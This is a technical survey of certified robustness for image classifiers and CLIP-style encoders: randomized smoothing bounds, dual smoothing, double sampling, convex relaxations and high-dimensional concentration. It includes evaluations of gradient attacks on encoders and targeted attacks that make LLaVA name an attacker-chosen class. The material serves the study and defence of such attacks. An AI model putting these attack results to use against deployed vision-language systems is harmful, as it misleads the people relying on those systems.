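The averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues suggests that if enlarging an image just repeats each pixel in a k × k block, the classifier can tolerate k times as much noise, and its ℓ2 radius becomes k times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of k, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

This is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because averaging violates their accuracy condition. A classifier that averages over blocks can lose a change in a single pixel value, but a photograph's label rarely depends on one. With σ = 3.2, the noisy copies of two images that differ by 1 in one pixel value share 88% of their probability. For two photographs 18 apart, roughly the distance between the closest enlarged photographs in the earlier comparison, the overlap is 0.5%. An ideal test given both photographs in advance could nearly always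 tell which one a noisy copy came from, even though the copy would look like pure noise to a person. A classifier's task is harder because it must recognise new photographs.

On real images, the benefit is much smaller than the argument implies. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has sides seven times as long as a CIFAR-10 photograph's, so full averaging would allow seven times the noise and seven times the ℓ2 radius. Xia and colleagues tested ordinary smoothing on both collections with σ at 0.25 and 0.5, taking the better result at each radius. It certified 42.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 42.6% of ImageNet photographs at 0.75. It certified 33.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 0.75 and 32.4% of ImageNet photographs at 1.25. At similar certified percentages, the radius was therefore about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large for ImageNet.

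This comparison is unfair to the larger images because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10. It is fairer to compare how much accuracy each classifier loses when the noise doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points on both datasets, from 76.2% to 66.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 57.2% on ImageNet. If it took seven times as much noise to have the same effect on ImageNet photographs, these noise levels would be equivalent to 0.036 and 0.071 on CIFAR-10, where we would expect a much smaller loss.

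Yang and colleagues' results for ℓ1 attacks support the same conclusion. Using uniform noise, they certified 43% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 42% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 2. At a radius of 4, they certified 18% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 25% of ImageNet photographs. This is probably because telling apart many similar classes depends on the added detail in a larger photograph, and averaging removes that detail along with the noise.

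### Using a second probability

The theorems assume that the certificate uses only the class share under one noise distribution. The share alone cannot rule out the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary, but more information about the classifier could. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that computes many statistics of the classifier but is about 100 times slower than using the class share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, report that adding gradient information helps only marginally and needs many samples.

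Their own method measures the share of correct answers under the original noise and also under a second distribution, usually the same noise restricted to vectors no longer than some length T. If the classifier is right for every noise vector in this shorter group, its errors must all lie outside a ball of radius T around the image, which rules out a flat boundary that cuts through the ball.

Here, near-perpendicularity helps the defender. A noise vector of length ρ is almost perpendicular to an attack of length ε, so their sum has length about √(ρ² + ε²). If ρ is σ√d and ε is 2% of that, the sum is only 0.02% longer than the noise. Nearly all the noisy copies that were inside the ball before the attack stay inside it.

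For this to work at every dimension, the lengths of the noise vectors must vary enough that such a small increase hardly matters. The squared length of Gaussian noise in 150,528 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.36% of its average. Li and colleagues use a generalised Gaussian distribution with the same average squared length but a standard deviation of at least 26% of it. They prove that, for a sufficiently large input dimension d and a classifier that makes no errors inside the ball, the certified radius is at least

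0.02 σ√d

The formula gives 7.8σ for a 224 × 224 photograph but only 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the constant is too small for the theorem to improve on ordinary smoothing. The formula and the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ attack grow at the same rate with dimension, so the σ needed to cover a given ℓ∞ budget does not depend on dimension. For a budget of 8/255, the theorem needs a σ of 50 × 8/255 ≈ 1.6. This is half the 3.2 that ordinary smoothing would need for a 224 × 224 photograph, but it is still very heavy noise.

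Finite sampling also limits the certificate, because no number of samples can prove that the classifier makes no errors inside the ball. Suppose the classifier errs beyond a flat boundary so far away that only 7 in 100,000 noisy copies cross it. Even 100,000 samples without an error cannot rule out such a boundary at 99.9% confidence, and an attack slightly longer than the distance to it would change the majority vote. For the noise in the theorem, that distance is roughly 4σ to 6σ, depending on how widely the lengths vary. The 7.8σ for a large photograph is therefore out of reach with 100,000 samples, and sampled certificates cannot keep growing as √d. Li and colleagues account for sampling error in their experiments, and double sampling still consistently gave larger radii than the standard certificate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

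### Splitting the image in two

The method of Xia and colleagues gives up a different assumption, that the base classifier may combine all the noisy pixels in any way. They divide each 2 × 2 block of pixels along its diagonals, which gives two smaller images with half the pixels each. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, each half still shows most of the scene. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the method averages the class shares. If the winning class has shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

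σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / √2

When both shares equal p, the radius is √2 σΦ⁻¹(p), about 41% more than ordinary smoothing gives with the same p. The smallest successful attack has to move each half by σΦ⁻¹(p). These two changes affect different pixels, so they are perpendicular and their combined length is √2 times that of either. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius rises from 0.82 to 1.16.

The table compares ordinary and dual smoothing for classifiers that Xia and colleagues trained on noisy images. The average radius covers correctly classified images.

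| Images | σ | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: average radius | Dual: accuracy | Dual: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 78.1% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66.4% | 0.54 | 64.4% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67.0% | 0.48 | 67.6% | 0.62 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57.2% | 0.73 | 54.0% | 0.84 |

The average radius rises by 11% to 30%, less than the ideal 41%, because each classifier sees only half the image. The gains also depend on the training method. With one that rewards consistent answers under noise, dual smoothing at the same noise levels certified 44.6% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 54.0% for ordinary smoothing.

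At a radius of 2 on ImageNet, Xia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0% for ordinary smoothing and 21.0% for dual smoothing. The 0% is due to sampling, because with 100,000 noisy copies and σ no higher than 0.5, ordinary smoothing cannot certify a radius above 1.91, however good the classifier is. The cap for dual smoothing is √2 times higher, at 2.69. Raising σ to 1 would also lift the cap for ordinary smoothing well above 2.

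Splitting the image in two improves the constant in the upper limit but doesn't change how the limit depends on dimension. Xia and colleagues describe their limit as falling more slowly with dimension, in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n for halves with m and n dimensions. But if both halves have d/2 dimensions, this sum is 2√2/√d, which falls at the same rate as the limit for an unsplit image. At fixed σ, the bound rises from about 5σ to about 7σ.

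### Smoothing in a smaller space

Photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) therefore project each input onto a subspace fitted to the data, with far fewer dimensions, and add noise only there. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, note that working in fewer dimensions can also reduce computation, whereas double sampling increases it.

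The projection discards any change perpendicular to the subspace, so such changes don't affect the classifier's output, however large they are. In the discarded directions, the certified region is therefore limited only by the range of pixel values, while its radius within the subspace is still σΦ⁻¹(p). Its volume can be far larger than that of a ball with the same radius, but the shortest successful attack may be no longer than before.

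Suppose the subspace has 1,000 dimensions. A random pattern of ±8/255 changes to a 224 × 224 photograph has an ℓ2 length of 12.2, of which only about 12.2 × √(1,000/150,528) ≈ 1.0 lies within the subspace. However, an attacker would not choose a random pattern. Brightening the whole photograph by 8/255 produces a change of the same ℓ2 length, and a subspace fitted to photographs almost certainly includes changes in overall brightness, so nearly all of the 12.2 survives the projection. Dropping the requirement to treat all directions alike therefore protects against most changes of a given length, but not against the worst one.

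### Knowing more about the network

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier. The worst-case classifier for ordinary smoothing jumps from 1 to 0 at a boundary, which a function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot do. If the score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, so does its average over noisy copies. An average score of 0.95 then stays above one half for any attack shorter than 0.45/L, regardless of the noise or the dimension. With σ = 0.5, this bound exceeds the usual radius of 0.82 only if L is below 0.55. The certificate no longer holds for an arbitrary classifier, and it brings back the problem of finding a small valid Lipschitz constant for a large network.

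*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a different method from the image-splitting one despite its name, chooses the noise level separately for each input. The paper proves that the usual guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. The method can therefore add heavy noise to easily recognised images to certify a large radius, and light noise to difficult ones so that they are still classified correctly. It performs well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level does, and it beats earlier methods of this kind at most radii. The ℓ∞ limit of order 1/√d still applies under the conditions of Yang and colleagues' theorem, which already allows the noise to vary with the input.

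## Does the model fail where the guarantee stops?

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that an input can be refused a certificate without being vulnerable. Finding out whether a model fails beyond its certified radius requires attacking it.

A successful attack shows that the model isn't robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper limit on the share on which the model is robust.

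### Attacks on the certified encoders

Xia and colleagues attacked the three encoders they had certified, with the denoiser and mapper in place and noise of σ = 0.5. The attacker knew every part of the system and tried to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings, the quantity the certificate protects. They used two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and APGD. PGD changes the image in small steps that lower the similarity, and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the budget. APGD does the same but adjusts its step size as it goes. The table shows the share of photographs whose similarity stayed above 0.5.

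| Encoder | Attack | ε = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 79.8% | 34.2% |
| CLIP | APGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | APGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | PGD | 95.8% | 73.6% | 38.2% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
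| EVA-CLIP | APGD | 92.2% | 57.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For CLIP, the certificate covers only 0.8% of photographs at a budget of 0.75. Yet at a budget of 2, APGD brought only 2% of photographs below 0.5. Judging by these attacks, the model still holds up on most photographs between these budgets, even though the certificate covers almost none of them. APGD succeeded on 41.8% of photographs at a budget of 4 and on 94.6% at a budget of 8. A better proof could not extend the guarantee to those photographs, because the model itself fails on them.

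Budgets of 4 and 8 are too small to turn a photograph into an unrelated one, so the failures at those sizes have another cause. A change of length 4 alters each value of a 224 × 224 colour image by about 2.6 steps of 1/255 on average. In the earlier comparison, the closest enlarged photographs of different classes were about 18 apart, more than twice the budget of 8.

These failures show how much choosing the direction of a perturbation matters. An attack of length 8 brought the similarity below 0.5 for nearly every photograph, while random noise 24 times as long typically leaves it at about 0.89.

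The gap between proof and attack differs between encoders. Interpolating between the tested budgets gives the budget at which half of the photographs still have a similarity above 0.5:

| Encoder | Half still certified | Half still survive APGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.45 | 4.6 | 10 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.52 | 3.8 | 7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.375 | 1.3 | 3 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that encoders with larger certified radii also tend to resist attacks better. That holds for EVA-CLIP, which has the smallest certified radii and resists attacks least. But SigLIP 2 has larger certified radii than CLIP and does slightly worse under APGD at every budget from 2 upwards. Certified radius is therefore an unreliable way to rank encoders by their resistance to attacks.

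### How far to trust the attacks

At a budget of 8, 79.8% of the photographs survived PGD on CLIP, but only 5.4% survived APGD. Testing with PGD alone would have made the encoder look far more robust than it is. An even stronger attack might also lower the 98.0% survival rate at a budget of 2.

There is some reason to expect that a stronger attack exists. A smoothed encoder's output is an average over noisy copies of the image, so an effective attack should also average over many noisy copies when choosing how to change the image. The paper does not report whether the attacks did this or how many steps they took.

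Averaging too few noisy copies can also make the model look weaker than it is. In a separate test at σ = 0.25, Xia and colleagues varied the number of copies that the encoder averages, and the mean similarity under attack rose from 0.450 with one copy to 0.590 with 8 and 0.609 with 64. If the attacked encoders in the table averaged only a few copies, averaging more would have raised some of the similarities from just below 0.5 to above it.

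The number of photographs is also unclear. Xia and colleagues count 90,000 attacked images in total, or 2,500 for each combination of encoder, attack and budget. But every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each came from 500 images. Either number is large enough to support the comparisons above.

### When the embedding turns but the label stays

The same attacks hardly affected the class labels. With CLIP, the system labelled 86.2% of photographs correctly under APGD at a budget of 16, compared with 86.7% certified as correct at a budget of 0. Even with EVA-CLIP, it labelled 82.4% correctly under the attack. Yet at a budget of 16, almost none of the embeddings still had a similarity above 0.5.

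These accuracies are weak evidence of how robust the labels are, because the attacks targeted the embedding. An attack can turn an embedding away from its original direction without moving it towards another class. For CLIP, the accuracy stayed between 86.2% and 87.0% as the budget rose from 0.5 to 16, which suggests that the attack had no effect on the labels. At a budget of 1, the certificate for the label covers 50.0% of photographs, and 87.0% were still classified correctly under APGD, so CLIP's true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. An attack on the label would look for the direction in which another class scores higher than the correct one, and it could bring the upper figure down a lot.

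Xia and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder. The attacker tried to make LLaVA name a particular wrong class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. For a 224 × 224 image, this budget allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 24, far beyond any of the cosine certificates. The comparison included FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on attacked images. The table shows the results for FOA, which Xia and colleagues describe as the strongest of their three attacks.

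| Encoder | Mean cosine, clean to attacked | Correct answers | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.437 | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 0.600 | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| FARE | 0.521 | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| FARE, smoothed | 0.681 | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.626 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 0.714 | 58.8% | 0.8% |

Smoothing helped every encoder, although no guarantee applies at this budget. The protection was limited. At 32/255, the smoothed original encoder answered correctly 35.2% of the time and gave the attacker's chosen answer 24.2% of the time.

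TeCoA kept a higher similarity than the smoothed original encoder but led to far fewer correct answers. Xia and colleagues think that training on attacked images moves the embeddings away from those that LLaVA was trained to use. The encoders may also differ in their baseline, the similarity they give to unrelated images. If TeCoA's baseline is higher, its 0.626 could be a weaker result than the original encoder's 0.600. The paper does not report the baselines, so the cosines of different encoders are hard to compare.

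### Ordinary changes to an image

Few of the images a model receives come from an attacker, but many have been compressed or blurred. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs in nine such ways, at various strengths. They then computed the embeddings with four versions of CLIP and two of DINO v2, Meta's image encoder. They measured stability by the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions of one photograph.

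All the embeddings have length 1, so this radius r sets a lower bound on their cosine similarity. Any two embeddings in the ball are at most 2r apart, so by the identity between distance and cosine, their similarity is at least 1 − 2r². The table applies this bound to the average radius on ImageNet for encoders of the same size.

| Change | CLIP: radius | CLIP: cosine at least | DINO v2: radius | DINO v2: cosine at least |
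|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.084 | 0.986 | 0.038 | 0.997 |
| Defocus blur | 0.108 | 0.977 | 0.146 | 0.957 |

These similarities are much higher than those under attack, but the small turns still reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing CLIP's image embeddings with embeddings of the class names. Accuracy fell from 68.4% on the originals to 65.1% with JPEG compression, 60.1% with defocus blur and 59.0% with frosted-glass blur. Across the nine changes, the average accuracy loss had a correlation of 0.92 with the average radius.

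This agrees with the earlier calculation for captions, where the similarity had to be as high as 0.997 to keep the right caption ahead. An encoder that keeps its similarity above 0.5 under attack may therefore already have lost much of its accuracy on such tasks. On these tasks, the model must start to fail at a smaller budget than the table of attacks suggests.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to give a photograph and its compressed versions similar embeddings. With a second training goal that kept the embeddings of unaltered photographs close to their old values, the radius fell to 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 68.0%. Without the second goal, the encoder became stable by no longer distinguishing between images, so the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%.

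### Why other proofs loosen as the budget grows

Smoothing is one of several kinds of proof that weaken faster than the model does. Another common kind tracks the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Many networks consist of ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the graph of each unit bends at 0. Finding the exact worst case over all allowed changes takes too much computation, because each unit may be on either side of its bend. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph with a larger region without inward bends, for which the worst case is much easier to find.

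Suppose the input of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 3 under some attack budget. The relaxed region is a triangle whose upper edge runs from output 0 at input −1 to output 3 at input 3. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. If halving the budget narrows the range to between 0 and 2, the ReLU outputs its input unchanged and the relaxation is exact. If doubling the budget widens the range to between −3 and 5, the error at input 0 grows to 1.875. Larger budgets leave more units whose input could be positive or negative, and they increase the error at each of these units, which then feeds into the next layer.

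*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a network. Certified training teaches the network to do well under such a proof by minimising the worst case that the relaxation allows, while adversarial training uses attacked images. The paper tests both kinds of network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

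On CIFAR-10, the best certified training had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences were up to 35 and 20 points. Certified training did better under attack only on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 budgets were small (36/255 for CIFAR-10 and 5/255 for Tiny ImageNet) because certified training gave error rates too high to be useful at larger budgets.

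De Bartolomeis and colleagues also used artificial data in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres in 10 dimensions, so that they could set the distance between the classes exactly. The disadvantage of certified training grew as the perturbation budget rose or as the spheres got closer. At large budgets, certified training could fail altogether, even with 500 examples, which should be plenty for such a simple problem.

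So a loose proof can lower a network's accuracy as well as understate its robustness, because a network trained to satisfy the proof has to defend against changes that no attacker could produce. The comparison slightly overstates how well adversarial training does, though, because attacks may miss some of an adversarially trained network's errors and no proof limits how many.

### Does high dimension make failures unavoidable?

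Between a budget of 2 and one of 8, the attacks on CLIP went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. One explanation is that the geometry of high-dimensional space makes such failures unavoidable for any model that ever makes mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind for points spread evenly over a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues extended it to other spaces. The argument takes a few steps:

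1. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius R in d input dimensions.
2. Of all sets with a given area, a round cap has the fewest points close to it. The classifier is therefore hardest to attack if its errors form a cap.
3. The height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of R/√d. A cap with 1% of the area starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator.
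4. All but 1% of the sphere lies higher than 2.33 standard deviations below the equator. A move of 4.65 standard deviations, or 4.65R/√d, therefore takes 99% of all points into the cap.

A 224 × 224 colour image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 194. If R is this length, R/√d is 0.5 and the distance is about 2.3, or 1.2% of R. For half of all points to be at least 8 away from any error, the classifier would have to misclassify less than one point in 10⁵⁷.

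The edge of the cap is nearly flat, which keeps the errors as far as possible from most images. The worst case for randomized smoothing also has a flat boundary, but there it brings the errors as near as possible to one particular image.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that images are spread evenly over a sphere. If they were, the same calculation would also apply to the true classes. With 1,000 classes of equal area, at least half of each class would lie within a distance of 0.10 of some other class. A change of that size can shift one pixel value by about 26 steps, which does not turn a photograph of a dog into one of anything else. Real photographs must therefore be spread much less evenly.

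Unequal variances alone can make the theorem much weaker. Suppose the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1. The images then have a standard deviation of 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39 along the direction that brightens every pixel equally, compared with 0.5 on the sphere. If the data are normally distributed with this spread, a classifier's errors could be about 180 away from most images, so the theorem would rule out nothing of interest.

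Later work supports this reply. Mahloujifar and colleagues later estimated how strongly images in standard collections concentrate, and found the effect too weak to explain how often attacks succeed. Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that robust classifiers can exist when the data lie in small regions of the input space. The encoder described earlier, with one coordinate per class, is a simple example. Neither result shows that training will produce such a classifier.

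### Attacks that leave the true label alone

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study the linear classifiers that training finds. A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of its dot product with a weight vector. One weight vector gives the true labels, and the model has learned another that points in a slightly different direction. An attack counts only if it changes the model's label without changing the true one.

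An attack perpendicular to the true weight vector leaves the true score unchanged. It can still change the model's score through the part of the learned vector that is perpendicular to the true one. Let m be the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors. For normally distributed inputs with equal variance in every direction and a typical length of 1, the probability that an ℓ2 attack of length ε exists is

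2Φ(ε√d √(1 − m²)) − 1

Suppose m = 0.99, so that the two vectors are only 8° apart, and ε is 0.02, or 2% of the input's length. About 6% of inputs are vulnerable with 784 input dimensions, rising to about 73% with 150,528. The share rises because the model's score for a typical input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the effect of a well-chosen change does not.

For any m strictly between −1 and 1, the probability tends to 1 as the dimension grows, but if m is 1, the probability is 0 in every dimension. High dimension therefore magnifies an error in what the model has learned but does not create one. The general version of the formula also depends on how the data vary. If the inputs vary a lot along the learned weight vector, most of them lie far from the boundary and are harder to attack. Image encoders are not linear, so these percentages do not carry over to them. Still, the formula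 shows how a model that is almost right can fail under small changes even though a better model for the same data would not.

### Guarantees that hold on average

One way to get more use out of a certificate is to stop requiring it to hold for every single input. The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, called ProxC, guarantees only that few attacked inputs slip through on average. It replaces most of the usual sampling with a single check:

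1. Take a few hundred unlabelled images and run the ordinary smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the model's confidence in its answer.
3. Set a confidence threshold so high that very few of the uncertified images pass it.
4. Add noise once to each new image, which an attacker may have changed, and approve its label if the confidence is above the threshold.

The threshold ensures that, on average, at most 5% of future images get approval even though an attack has changed their label. The table shows the share of images whose label is both correct and approved, for this method and for ordinary smoothing, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

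| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary smoothing | Guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

Ordinary smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image, and ProxC ran it 51 times, 50 of them to choose the label. The larger version of LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14 with a single run per image, and its guarantee holds for each certified image.

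The guarantee on average weakens quickly as the radius grows because a larger attack can raise the chance of a wrong approval more. By the lemma about smoothed scores, keeping this chance at 5% under an attack of length r requires a wrong-approval rate of at most Φ(−1.645 − r/σ) on the unattacked calibration images. This limit is 0.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The method counts one extra failure to be safe, so it would need about 1,200 calibration images to reach 0.08%, and the experiments used 200 to 500. This probably explains the missing value at 0.75. A variant that takes thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image reaches that radius with a different network.

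The rate of wrong approvals is an average, so it may exceed 5% for a rare class. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not choose which images to start from. An attacker who can pick the easiest images could succeed more often than the average rate indicates.

Apart from the permitted 5%, the method approves only images that the certificate it replaces would also have covered. One could presumably calibrate the method for cosine similarity instead of labels, using the certificate of Xia and colleagues. It could then approve at most about 6% of the photographs for CLIP at a budget of 0.75, even though all the photographs survived both attacks at a budget of 1.
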